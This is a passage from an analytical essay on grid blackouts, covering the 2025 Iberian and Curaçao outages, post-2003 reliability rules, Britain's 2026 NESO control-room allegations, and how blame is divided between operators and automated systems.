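Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland grid about six months before the Wyoming outage, in a failure nearly as fast. On 28 April 2025, voltage in Spain climbed for about a minute and power plants began to disconnect. The peninsula separated from France and Morocco 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation. Spanish operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand.

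According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies that succeeded UCTE, set up a panel of 49 experts led by engineers from Austria and Hungary. The panel summarised its conclusions in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). A committee chaired by Spain's energy minister had already published the Spanish government's account, *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, in June 2025. It gives the operators' switching minute by minute but redacts the names of most plants, because only one of the 67 organisations consulted had freely agreed to publication.

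### How high voltage spread

Many lines in Spain were carrying too little power, whereas New York, Ohio and Italy had lost lines that were carrying too much. Demand was low on that mild Monday, and renewable plants supplied 82 percent of the electricity. Lightly loaded lines push voltage up, so the grid relied partly on power plants to hold it down by absorbing reactive power.

When voltage gets too high, relays disconnect power plants to protect them. A plant that was absorbing reactive power then stops doing so, and the lines that carried its output become more lightly loaded and produce more reactive power. This raises the voltage at neighbouring plants, whose relays may then disconnect them too.

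| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb across the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
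| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current line to France disconnects, about a second after the links to Morocco |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

Automatic load shedding worked as intended, but it was built for shortages of generation. As the frequency fell, it disconnected pumps and then customers, which reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage, as had happened in New York in 1977.

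UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the key problem was ineffective voltage control in Spain. Many commentators blamed renewable energy or a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, but the panel's simulations showed that Spain would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia.

### Why many generators did not react to voltage

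Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output whatever the voltage did. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, a study they revised after the panel's final report, give the relation as

Q = P × tan(arccos(pf))

where P is the plant's output in megawatts, Q is its reactive power in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) and pf is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, Q is about a fifth of P. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, which means that they absorbed roughly 100 MVAr less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. The loss near Granada removed another 165 MVAr.

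The owners of these plants were mostly following the rules. Spain's solar association argued that the regulations did not let renewable plants control voltage, even though the plants had the technology to do it (Strategic Energy, 2025).

Conventional plants did have to respond to voltage, but few of them were running. The government committee counted eleven thermal plants with this duty at 12:30, four of them nuclear, as well as some hydroelectric plants. EPRI, an electricity research institute, said the number of large generators able to control voltage was the lowest in recent years.

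The rule for these plants was also weak. Each plant used the local voltage to calculate how much reactive power it should supply or absorb. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, took 12 samples an hour and counted the service as delivered if at least 9 met the target. The rule did not say how fast a plant had to respond, and a plant that fell short paid no penalty. On the morning of the blackout, several large plants met the target in fewer than 75 percent of the samples. The panel reported this but did not decide whether they had broken the rule, because some might have had exemptions.

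### The 435-kilovolt limit

Spain's main grid runs at a nominal 400 kilovolts. The standard European upper limit for such a grid is 420, which Portugal used, but Spanish rules allowed voltage to reach 435 on occasion. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. Red Eléctrica could therefore be within its own limit at a voltage where some plants were allowed to disconnect.

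The real margin was sometimes smaller, because many relays measure voltage inside a plant, behind a transformer. Transformers can adjust the voltage ratio between their two sides, but they typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step. If the ratio is still set for an earlier, lower voltage, the relay can measure an excessive voltage while the main grid is within its limits.

This may have happened near Granada. Red Eléctrica measured about 418 kilovolts on the grid just before the transformer disconnected. The relay on the other side of the transformer measured about 243 kilovolts on 220-kilovolt equipment, which would normally correspond to about 440 on the main grid. The owner said the relay was set correctly and worked properly, but could not say what ratio the transformer was using. The government committee thought the data could fit a premature disconnection. Spanish rules required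 plants there to tolerate brief overvoltages, and this relay seemed to act immediately.

Ordinary contingency analysis would have missed this danger, because it checks voltages on the main grid after a failure, not at relays inside plants. Albustami and Taha wrote a program that checks voltages at the relays and tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every event that caused a second plant to disconnect within the time the relays took to act. That is encouraging, but a real control room would also need good data about privately owned plants, which even the panel struggled to get.

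### How calming the oscillations raised voltage

The operators had spent much of the previous half hour on a different problem. At 12:03, power and voltage began to oscillate across the peninsula about once every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced the oscillation to power electronics in southern Spain, and the government committee had noticed a solar plant in Badajoz province whose output was swinging by about 70 percent. A slower oscillation, of a type well known in Europe, followed at 12:19. Growing oscillations can split a grid, so the operators had to respond.

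Red Eléctrica and the French grid company, RTE, had agreed on a protocol for this. Its options included:

- connecting more lines
- reducing Spanish exports to France
- holding the flow on the direct-current link constant
- running more pumps at Spanish hydroelectric plants.

Red Eléctrica used the first three. It cut scheduled exports to France from 2,300 megawatts to 1,500, and later to 1,000. By the committee's count, it connected seven 400-kilovolt lines after 12:03, in addition to three it had connected that morning because of smaller oscillations. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) puts the total at 11 and, like the committee, finds that the extra lines reduced the oscillations but worsened the overvoltage. The first large oscillation died away in less than five minutes and the second in less than four.

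Operators had left those lines disconnected because demand was low and extra lines would raise voltage. Reducing exports also raised voltage, because the lines towards the border then carried less power. Spain also had to generate less, and plants with a fixed power factor absorbed less reactive power as they cut their output.

Some of these effects were delayed. At 12:20 Red Eléctrica contacted the Portuguese grid company to reduce exports to Portugal from 12:30, again to calm the oscillations. Red Eléctrica later gave this change as one reason plants were cutting output during the final rise in voltage.

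The panel said the measures had worked and had left voltage within the permitted range. It would be hard to blame operators for following an agreed protocol against a real danger. The protocol is easier to criticise, because the committee lists no measure from it to offset the rise in voltage. Running more pumps would have put more load on the lines, but pumps were already using almost 3,000 megawatts, and it is unclear how many more were available.

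### The reactors that stayed disconnected

The operators' main tool against high voltage was the shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power. Once connected, a reactor responds automatically, absorbing about 10 percent more when voltage rises by 5 percent. But in Spain, an operator had to decide to connect it and then carry out the switching.

Voltage had dipped during the oscillations, at one substation to just below 375 kilovolts. The operators responded by disconnecting reactors, and connected some again when voltage recovered:

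| Time | What the operators did with reactors |
|---|---|
| 12:04 to 12:05 | Disconnected four |
| 12:17 to 12:24 | Disconnected four more |
| 12:26 to 12:28 | Connected five |

Only three of the five reactors were among the eight that the operators had just disconnected, so five of those eight were still off, according to the committee's list. At 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The panel found that the operators could not connect the rest in time. Its simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It recommended that grid companies control reactors automatically.

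With hindsight, the operators should have connected more reactors at 12:28. But voltage peaked at about that time, and by 12:30 it was between 410 and 420 kilovolts and still falling. Operators who had just dealt with two episodes of low voltage had good reason not to connect more.

The decisions to disconnect reactors are more questionable, though they look more like debatable judgements than clear errors. The lowest voltage readings came at the bottom of swings lasting a few seconds, and the operators were already taking other steps that would raise voltage. But they could not know whether the oscillations would die away, and they reversed part of the switching within minutes.

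### How much time the operators had

The operators' deadline for acting could be set at 12:32:57, when the loss near Granada occurred, or at about 12:33:18, when the voltage at one substation passed the level that plants had to withstand. The committee considered further disconnections to be expected after that point.

| Possible first sign | Time until the loss near Granada (12:32:57) | Time until mass disconnections (about 12:33:18) |
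|---|---|---|
| Voltage begins to vary widely (10:30) | About 2 hours | About 2 hours |
| Voltage rises after the second oscillation (12:22) | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| The final climb begins (12:32:00) | 57 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Plants near Granada disconnect (12:32:57) | None | 21 seconds |

The operators' switching shows roughly how long they needed to act. They disconnected the first reactors at 12:04, about a minute after the first large oscillation appeared. When voltage rose after the second oscillation ended at about 12:22, they connected the first reactor four minutes later and the fifth after six minutes, though they had less reason to hurry because voltage was within its limits. They therefore probably needed one to four minutes to switch the first reactor and longer to switch several.

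At best, an operator who reacted as soon as the final voltage rise began might have connected one or two reactors before the mass disconnections. Nobody can say whether that would have been enough. Even to do that, the operator would have had to recognise the danger immediately, though voltage had been moving up and down all morning.

Spain's high voltage limit made the danger harder to recognize. At the Olmedilla substation, voltage climbed from 413 to 428 kilovolts in the 57 seconds before the first large loss, near Granada, so an alarm set at 435 would not have sounded in that time. If the climb was steady, an alarm set at 420 would have sounded at about 12:32:27. Operators would then have had about 30 seconds before the Granada loss and 50 before the mass disconnections, but their fastest switching had taken a minute.

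According to the final report, as cited by Albustami and Taha, manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. By then, only equipment that adjusts itself, such as generators with dynamic voltage control, could have limited the rise in voltage. Bialek (2026) adds, in slides for a Cambridge seminar, that the rise was not unexpected. If so, the organisations that had left such a fast problem to manual control are mainly responsible.

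A person could have made a difference earlier in the day. Red Eléctrica wanted more generators that could control voltage, and from about 12:18 it asked plants in the south how soon they could start. The fastest plant needed an hour and a half, even though it was still warm from running until 09:00. At 12:26 Red Eléctrica confirmed that plant for a 14:00 start. To have it running by 12:32, the operators would have had to order it by about 11:00.

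By 11:00 the operators had some warning. Voltage had been varying widely since 10:30, when solar plants cut output while electricity prices were negative, and several companies contacted the control room about it during the morning. But voltage on the main grid remained within the permitted range, and the large oscillations were still an hour away. Ordering the plant then would have been cautious and, in retrospect, a good decision, but the rules in force gave the operators no clear reason to do it. The people who scheduled generation the day before had more time to consider how many such plants Spain needed, and the argument over fault has centred largely on their work.

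### The dispute over fault

According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel's members included an expert from Red Eléctrica and three from Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC. The panel stated that it did not mean to allocate or imply liability, which was a matter for the national authorities, but several of its findings are relevant to what Red Eléctrica and the power companies have said about each other.

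Red Eléctrica (2025) said in June that some plants had disconnected incorrectly and that others had not complied with the rules on voltage control. It said its own daily calculations had been appropriate and had always assumed that every plant would meet its obligations. It recommended that all types of generation provide dynamic voltage control.

The power companies blamed Red Eléctrica. Their association, aelēc, commissioned a report that said the blackout could have been prevented. According to the report, as summarised in Strategic Energy's *“The blackout could have been prevented,” states the latest aelėc report* (2025), Spain had been operating with only 60 percent of its usual margin for absorbing reactive power, and Andalusia with 7.5 percent of its potential. These figures come from a party to the dispute.

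| Allegation | Made by | What the panel found |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional plants did too little to control voltage | Red Eléctrica | Several missed the 75 percent target; no ruling on whether they broke the rules |
| Plants disconnected when they should have stayed on | Red Eléctrica | Many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid |
| Red Eléctrica left too little capacity to absorb reactive power | Power companies | More reserve could have prevented the cascade; no ruling on who should have provided it |

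Red Eléctrica's assumption that every plant would comply is a weak defence. The operator checked afterwards how well plants had followed their targets, for payments and monthly reports. If those reports showed repeated shortfalls, it should not have planned as though there were none. Even full compliance would have guaranteed little, since a plant could comply while missing its target in a quarter of samples, and there was no limit on how slowly it could respond. EPRI also noted that Red Eléctrica's network plan called for a minimum number of large generators to be in service at all times, though this does not show that the number on 28 April was below the minimum.

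The margin that the power companies accuse Red Eléctrica of neglecting depended partly on conventional plants, several of which delivered less than their targets that morning. Any plant that disconnects too early also reduces the margin. This weakens the companies' argument, but both sides' criticisms of each other could be correct.

WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not determine why some plants had disconnected before the blackout. Their owners said they had no fault recordings. According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*, the grid companies in Portugal and France had supplied their data promptly, while a lack of cooperation from organisations in Spain held back the conclusions. An owner without recordings may have done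 nothing wrong, but the lack of recordings makes any wrongdoing harder to prove.

By December 2026 the CNMC had opened proceedings and proposed its first fines, but the proceedings remain open and the fines are still only accusations. The CNMC was also partly involved itself, because it had confirmed that voltages up to 435 kilovolts could occasionally occur. The panel urged regulators in general to check whether their rules worked and to back them with incentives and penalties, which the Spanish rule on reactive power had lacked.

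The main accusations are against companies, over how Red Eléctrica scheduled generation and how the plants' owners ran and protected their equipment. In New York in 1977, by contrast, an operator ignored an obvious remedy for more than 20 minutes. The people on shift in Spain used the remedies they had, and the other equipment still available to them needed more time to act than the final voltage rise allowed.

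### Curaçao and the change of mode

An operator on the Caribbean island of Curaçao did act in time four months later, but the action had an effect the operator probably did not expect. The island lost power at 02:51 on 27 August 2025. Aqualectra, the island's utility, restored it to most households that afternoon and to the last customers at 01:08 the next morning, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Aqualectra Explains Cause of Island-Wide Blackout and Outlines Next Steps* (2025).

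The engineering firm DNV investigated the Curaçao blackout, and the island's regulator then commissioned Laborelec, part of the energy company ENGIE, to review its investigation. Curaçao Chronicle's *Report Reveals Chain of Events Behind Curaçao’s August 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the review's findings.

The trouble began with a large change in wind generation. The generating units at Aqualectra's Dokweg plant increased their output to compensate because they were in droop mode, in which a unit raises its output when frequency falls and lowers it when frequency rises. One unit reached its temperature limit and automatically cut back. This happened five times in a row.

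The operator then switched that unit to a mode that holds output constant, presumably to stop it from running into its temperature limit. Laborelec called the intervention understandable in the circumstances.

The operator's command solved the temperature problem, but it also put the unit into constant power factor, the arrangement that had made Spanish wind and solar plants unresponsive. The unit stopped supporting the island's voltage. Its reactive power setting was also wrong for the conditions, so it began to worsen the reactive power balance.

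Laborelec named an unclear procedure for changing modes and the engines' control logic as two major contributors. Con Edison's master switch in 1977 also served two functions, but the operator there had apparently turned it the wrong way. The control in Curaçao could do harm even when an operator used it correctly for its obvious purpose.

More time would not necessarily have helped the Curaçao operator, because someone who does not know that a command has a second effect has no reason to look for it. The operator would be more at fault if the screen had clearly shown the new voltage mode, or if training had covered it. Laborelec's criticism of the procedure suggests that Aqualectra had not made the effect clear enough.

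The regulator's summary was less critical of the company. Curaçao Chronicle (2026) reported that the regulator attributed the blackout to an unfortunate sequence of technical events, not to the deficiencies that earlier investigations had identified. The regulator may be right about the earlier deficiencies, but "unfortunate" understates how much Aqualectra could have controlled. Aqualectra wrote the procedure and ran the engines, and after the blackout it changed both the procedure and the logic. Laborelec's inspectors found the new instructions displayed where operators at Dokweg could see them.

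Curaçao Chronicle's *Aqualectra Clarifies Cause of August Power Blackout* reported that the utility told the island's parliament wind had triggered the collapse but was not its root cause. Laborelec's findings support that distinction. They also suggest that a faster device could have made the operator's intervention unnecessary, because Laborelec thought a battery system that Aqualectra had not finished commissioning would "very likely" have prevented the blackout. Laborelec still recommended more tests of how the diesel generators control voltage, and better coordination between their limiters and protective relays.

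After the blackout, Aqualectra also switched the transformers that adjust voltage at another plant from automatic to manual control. The European panel, by contrast, wanted Spain's manual reactors to become automatic. The two changes are compatible, because an automatic device can act quickly and still make a disturbance worse if its settings do not suit the rest of the grid.

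## Rules on operators' tools, authority and protection since 2003

An inquiry can recommend changes, but a legislature, regulator or standards body usually has to turn them into duties. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force made 46 recommendations in its 2004 report. It noted that the 2003 blackout shared several contributing factors with earlier ones, which meant that parts of the industry had not acted on the lessons of those blackouts. For example, staff at New York's utility regulator asked for fixed terminology after the 1977 blackout, and the Task Force still had to ask for standard definitions of key terms in 2004.

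### Protecting operators who shed load

Recommendation 8 addressed the reluctance to shed load. The Task Force asked legislatures and regulators to rule out liability suits against operators, whether companies or individuals, who shed load under approved guidelines. It also asked them to state publicly that shedding load under those guidelines is not a sign of operator failure.

The Task Force reasoned that shedding enough load in time would have kept the blackout within northern Ohio, but that operators might hesitate to shed load if they could be sued or punished for it. Operators can't prove that shedding load prevented a blackout, so without protection they could face more legal trouble for preventing one than for letting one happen.

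The Task Force gave no example with its recommendation of an operator who had held back for fear of a lawsuit. That fear probably mattered little in Ohio, where none of the four organisations called for load shedding. New York in 1977 is a more plausible example, because the system operator knew his lines were overloaded and had been told the remedy, but why he held back is still unclear.

The proposed protection covered only load shedding, and only under approved guidelines, so it depended on the employer having written suitable ones. FirstEnergy's emergency plan in 2003 was mainly for generation shortages, so an operator who had blacked out part of Cleveland to reduce the load on a power line might have been acting outside the plan, and therefore without protection.

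The other gap was in protection from retaliation, which the recommendation's title called for but only the public statement addressed. A manager could still have moved an operator to a worse job after an unpopular decision. Because this was only a recommendation, it gave operators no legal protection until a legislature or regulator acted on it.

### Making the standards enforceable

The Task Force's first recommendation was mandatory standards, and it called their enactment by Congress the single most important step for the United States. In early 2004, if NERC found a serious violation, its board could tell the company to correct it. If the company did not respond, the board could only ask government authorities for help.

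NERC also got its money from the industry it was supposed to police. Its 2004 budget of $13 million came from the regional reliability councils, which collected dues from grid companies and other market participants. The Task Force wanted to replace the dues with a regulated surcharge on transmission rates. It expected NERC's costs to grow, but thought the increase would be small compared with the cost of a major blackout. By the lowest estimate, the 2003 blackout cost the United States $4 billion, about 300 times NERC's annual budget.

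Under the bills before Congress, an independent organisation would write the standards, and FERC would approve each one or send it back with reasons. The industry would be fairly represented in choosing the organisation's directors. Regions could adopt stricter rules but not weaker ones. The Task Force also wanted Canada to enforce identical or compatible standards, because the two countries share a grid.

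The Task Force suggested that FERC look at two existing ways to press companies to follow the reliability standards until a law passed. In the West, many companies wrote the standards into their contracts for buying power. In the Northeast, companies that broke the rules faced increasing scrutiny from their peers and the public. The standards were mandatory by the 2011 blackout, and the resulting penalties fell on organisations, not on the people on shift.

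Enforcement also requires a way of finding violations before a blackout exposes them. NERC planned compliance audits, to check whether a company could document that it met the standards, and readiness audits, to check whether it could do the job. The difference matters because a company can have a good policy and not follow it. In 2011, the Imperial Irrigation District's policy required a daily study of the next day's grid, but the district was not following it.

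NERC planned to audit the readiness of every grid company and reliability coordinator within three years, but the Task Force wanted the first round finished sooner. The Task Force also wanted compliance audit teams to include people from outside the region and from other industries, such as nuclear power, aerospace and air traffic control.

### What the companies had to provide

In February 2004 NERC ordered FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM to correct the problems that had contributed to the blackout by 30 June. It ordered emergency training across the industry by the same date. The Task Force endorsed these orders and recommended additions. The most relevant measures put the duty on organisations:

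| Problem in 2003 | Measure ordered or recommended in 2004 | Who had to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy had few ways to cut load quickly | The ability to cut 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron within 10 minutes | FirstEnergy |
| MISO lacked full authority over FirstEnergy | A review of its agreements to confirm that it could direct emergency action, including load shedding | MISO |
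| Operators had little practice in emergencies | At least five days a year of emergency training and drills | All grid companies and reliability coordinators |
| Nobody noticed the breach of the N-1 rule | Contingency analysis at least every 10 minutes | FirstEnergy and MISO |
| IT staff did not tell operators about computer failures | No change to the effectiveness of monitoring tools without the operators' knowledge and consent | FirstEnergy and MISO |

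The requirement to be able to shed load within 10 minutes would have made a difference in 2003. If FirstEnergy's operators had started a 10-minute contingency analysis at 15:42, when one of them reported the computer fault, they would have had about 14 minutes left to cut load, and with the new capability they could have finished about 4 minutes before the cascade. If they had acted on AEP's second call at 15:19, and had taken 10 minutes to establish that the alarms were dead, 10 to run the analysis and 10 to cut load, they would have finished at 15:49, about 17 minutes before the cascade. The requirement allowed FirstEnergy to use automatic or manual load shedding, lower voltage, or agreements with customers to reduce their demand.

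Operators also needed to know who had authority to use the equipment. NERC told FirstEnergy to write an emergency plan with criteria for recognising an emergency and procedures for shedding load on its operators' orders. Either those operators or MISO could order 1,500 megawatts of load to be shed, so the operators would not have needed to wait for MISO.

The Task Force also asked for industry-wide definitions of "normal", "alert" and "emergency" conditions, and for a clear statement of who could do what in each. It said the organisations involved in 2003 had not agreed on whether there was an emergency. The "alert" stage allowed for the fact that people can't stay highly vigilant indefinitely, as Bainbridge had argued two decades earlier. An alert might have been justified in Ohio by 13:31, when a generator shut down in an area already short of reactive power. The first main line failed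 more than 90 minutes later.

Operators with clear authority to act have much less excuse for waiting for approval. A rule that gives them this authority therefore also makes it fairer to blame them for not acting, provided they have the information and equipment they need.

**Training.** Companies had to provide the five days of emergency training, using realistic simulations, to everyone responsible for running or monitoring the main grid in real time. This was in addition to any other required training. The Task Force also wanted to train IT staff, supervisors and planners. IT staff in particular needed to understand what information operators rely on. This addressed a failure at FirstEnergy, where technicians had restarted the alarm computer without asking the operators whether alarms were arriving.

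The Task Force also suggested testing whether operators could handle unexpected situations, since written tests of factual knowledge could not measure this. FirstEnergy's operators had passed NERC's certification, which barely covered emergencies.

If contingency analysis had been running every 10 minutes in 2003, it would have found the N-1 breach by about 15:16, some 50 minutes before the cascade, without relying on an operator to notice that a line was missing. However, the software also had to notify the operators, and a notice sent through the frozen alarm program might never have reached them.

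The rule about consent would have helped at MISO, where an analyst switched off the state estimator's automatic cycle and went to lunch. If operators had known, they could have asked for it to be switched back on. At FirstEnergy, the rule might have prompted a telephone call at 14:54, when IT staff began work on the computers. But the alarm program had stopped by itself 40 minutes earlier, which a rule about changes made by staff does not cover.

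NERC also told FirstEnergy to install the known corrections to its software. The Task Force wanted independent experts to test and certify the industry's energy management systems every year. Annual tests would probably not have caught this bug, which had not appeared in more than three million hours of operation. A more promising proposal was to give control rooms an electronic map of the grid, or an equivalent, with data that did not pass through the main energy management system. Such a map could have shown FirstEnergy's operators the failed lines even though the alarms had stopped. An automatic check on the alarm program, which later rules took up, would have addressed the problem more directly.

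Employers had to provide all these things but did not necessarily pay for them. The Task Force said companies would not invest in reliability unless they expected to recover the cost, and it asked regulators to confirm that they could recover it through transmission rates. Electricity customers would therefore pay much of the cost. That seems reasonable, since customers benefit from a reliable grid, but it weakens any argument that companies could not afford adequate tools.

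### Why a required tool may not be enough

Such rules are hard to judge by counting blackouts, because large ones are rare and those that operators prevent may attract little attention. Later cases show that a company can have a tool and still get little benefit from it. In 2011 the Imperial Irrigation District's software found the weak transformers in good time, but its alarms made no sound. In Wyoming in 2025, staff at the reliability coordinator RC West no longer trusted the software that was warning them.

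A rule that only requires an analysis every 10 minutes would not have solved either problem. A better test would measure whether operators notice a simulated danger, believe the warning and act in time. The readiness audits and realistic drills proposed in 2004 could measure this if auditors timed the response, as nuclear regulators recommend for manual actions during fires.

Operators also need to be able to report unreliable tools and colleagues' mistakes. The protection proposed in 2004 would not have helped them do this, because it covered only load shedding. In 2026, a dispute over the control room of Britain's national grid operator raised questions about how freely staff could speak and whether they could act without interference.

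### Britain's heatwave in June 2026

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a publicly owned body, balances supply and demand on Britain's grid. In the week of 22 June 2026, extreme heat strained the grid. Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, records in its *Post-event regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* (2026) that on 23 June NESO issued an emergency instruction on its link to the Netherlands and asked for emergency assistance on a link to France. NESO also issued notices asking the market for more spare generation on 24 and 26 June.

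No customers lost power. In *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, blamed a combination of low wind, reduced gas generation, high demand and unfavourable flows on the links to other countries. Dyke said frequency and voltage had stayed within limits and no lines or cables had been overloaded. However, EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026) reported that frequency spent long periods below 49.8 hertz, the bottom of NESO's normal range, on the evening of 23 June. It stayed within the wider range that the law allows.

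Jones (2026) reported in August, in *Energy minister accused of misleading MPs over grid safety limits*, that leaked NESO papers recorded five "constraint breaches" on 23 June. This does not necessarily contradict Dyke. Grid companies often cap the flow across a group of lines to meet the N-1 rule, and a grid can break that rule even when no line is overloaded. If these were breaches of such caps, the grid could have been less secure than the rules required without any visible damage. Ofgem has not yet decided whether the grid was secure.

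### The allegations about records and interference

In early July Claire Coutinho, then the opposition's energy spokeswoman, said a NESO whistleblower had contacted her. According to IET's *Neso launches independent probe into blackout cover up allegations*, the whistleblower claimed that senior managers had warned control-room staff not to leave a paper trail of their efforts to stabilise the grid. The alleged aim was to prevent the decisions from being disclosed through freedom of information requests. On 7 July Coutinho asked the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees those requests, to investigate.

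In a letter to Ofgem, NESO (2026) described a further allegation that, to protect the organisation's reputation, corporate affairs staff had urged the control room not to take certain stabilising actions. Staff allegedly used "live documents", so no record of the interventions survived.

If true, this pressure would differ from the one the Task Force had worried about. A law shielding operators from liability suits would not help an operator whose managers wanted to avoid bad publicity. NESO took several conspicuous steps that week, including the emergency instruction and public requests for more generation. This is some evidence that concern about publicity did not control every decision, but it does not rule out interference in others.

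The claim about records is just as serious, because inquiries into earlier blackouts relied heavily on records made at the time. Telephone transcripts settled what the New York dispatcher had said in 1977, but investigators of the Italian blackout had no recording of the disputed call. Reliable records can expose an operator's mistake, but they can also show that he asked for help or followed a bad instruction.

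A live document can be a poor record if it does not save each change with its time and author. A similar problem arose at FirstEnergy, where an operator apparently added a log entry about the alarm failure after the event. In 2004 the Task Force recommended a standing procedure for investigations that would name in advance which agencies would arrange interviews with control-room staff and order companies to preserve records.

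### What the Eversheds Sutherland review found

On 9 July, NESO's legal director asked the law firm Eversheds Sutherland to investigate. Ofgem told NESO's chief executive in *Reviews of system conditions and operation at the end of June* (2026) that the investigation had to fully examine the allegations about records and interference. NESO published updated terms of reference in August.

NESO was therefore paying for an investigation of itself, though with some safeguards. NESO's *Independent investigation concludes allegations against…* (2026) explains that the lawyers reported to a panel chaired by an independent non-executive director of NESO, and that any employee could contact them anonymously. This arrangement was more independent than an investigation by the managers concerned, but less independent than one commissioned by the regulator.

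The lawyers interviewed 36 witnesses and reported on 19 October. According to EconoTimes's summary of the review, they found no evidence that anyone had told staff to delete, alter or suppress records, or that corporate affairs staff had directly interfered in the control room's decisions. Their remit did not include deciding whether the grid had met its security standards.

This counts against the allegations, though the interviews matter more than the absence of a written order, because a search of documents might miss an instruction given only by word of mouth. Thirty-six witnesses is a substantial number, and the promise of anonymity gave staff some reason to speak openly. Someone who feared being identified from the details of a shift might still have stayed silent.

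The review also does not rule out subtler pressure. Operators may avoid a step because they expect managers to dislike it, even if nobody has forbidden it. The lawyers' other findings are less reassuring on this point. *Neso boss Fintan Slye resigns as government backs fresh leadership* (Young, 2026) reported that they found engineers under "high levels of stress and concern" about their ability to ensure an adequate supply, and a "significant disconnect" between the control room and NESO's leadership. Some witnesses said senior leaders did not properly understand the work or the pressure on staff.

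The lawyers' recommendations covered working practices, internal controls and how NESO handles staff concerns. NESO accepted all of them, and its board is to oversee the work. The whistleblower's decision to approach a politician may mean some staff did not trust the internal channels, although people can have other reasons for going outside. The stress and the poor relationship with management make distrust more plausible, but they do not show that anyone suffered reprisals.

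Fintan Slye resigned as chief executive of NESO on 3 December. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, told Parliament that NESO's board wanted fresh leadership and that the government agreed. Slye said it was the right moment to leave, as NESO had become a much larger organisation. His resignation does not show that the original allegations were true. So far the consequences have fallen on him, and the review's recommendations are for NESO rather than individual operators to carry out.

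### Ofgem's separate inquiry

Ofgem is examining whether the grid was secure and whether NESO followed the required procedures, which the lawyers could not examine. It is also considering whether workplace culture or worries about reputation affected decisions, a broader question than whether corporate affairs staff interfered directly.

For this inquiry, Ofgem used a condition of NESO's licence to make it analyse the week's events. NESO said the people doing this work would be independent of the control room. They must send their final report to Ofgem by 11 December 2026, and Ofgem aims to publish its conclusions on grid security by 31 January 2027.

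Ofgem's *Regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* requires the review team to establish what the control room decided and why, and to identify any breaches of the rules. The team must also say whether the control room's records are good enough to answer those questions. Inadequate records would be a serious failing by NESO even if nobody ordered staff to hide anything, and operators who had acted properly might be unable to prove it.

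## How people divide blame between humans and machines

Good records can show what an operator did, but someone still has to decide how much of the failure was the operator's fault. Researchers have studied how people judge this when a person and a machine share a task, mostly with cars, drones and medical or office software. The person in these cases is often in a similar position to a grid operator, because the machine does much of the work and the person is supposed to step in when it fails.

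### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and more water drained away. The operators could not read the water level directly and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential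 commission later found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable. Her argument is about how organisations design and certify automated systems as well as about unfair blame. Under US certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot can't cope with the sudden handover, every certified part has still worked correctly, so only the pilot can have failed. The rules can therefore direct blame at the pilot even if nobody is looking for a scapegoat.

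She expects this to happen mainly just after a well-publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that it had malfunctioned. The public did not hear about the accidents until almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

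The blackouts only partly fit Elish's argument. The day after the 2006 disturbance, E.ON blamed human misjudgement and ruled out technical failure, as she would predict. But Con Edison's first explanations of the 1977 blackout focused on the weather and the equipment. Elish examined a few prominent accidents and mostly American attitudes to them, so she shows that moral crumple zones can form but not how common they are.

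### Hindsight bias

Anyone who judges an operator after a blackout knows the outcome, which the operator did not know during the shift. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing an outcome in three experiments published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

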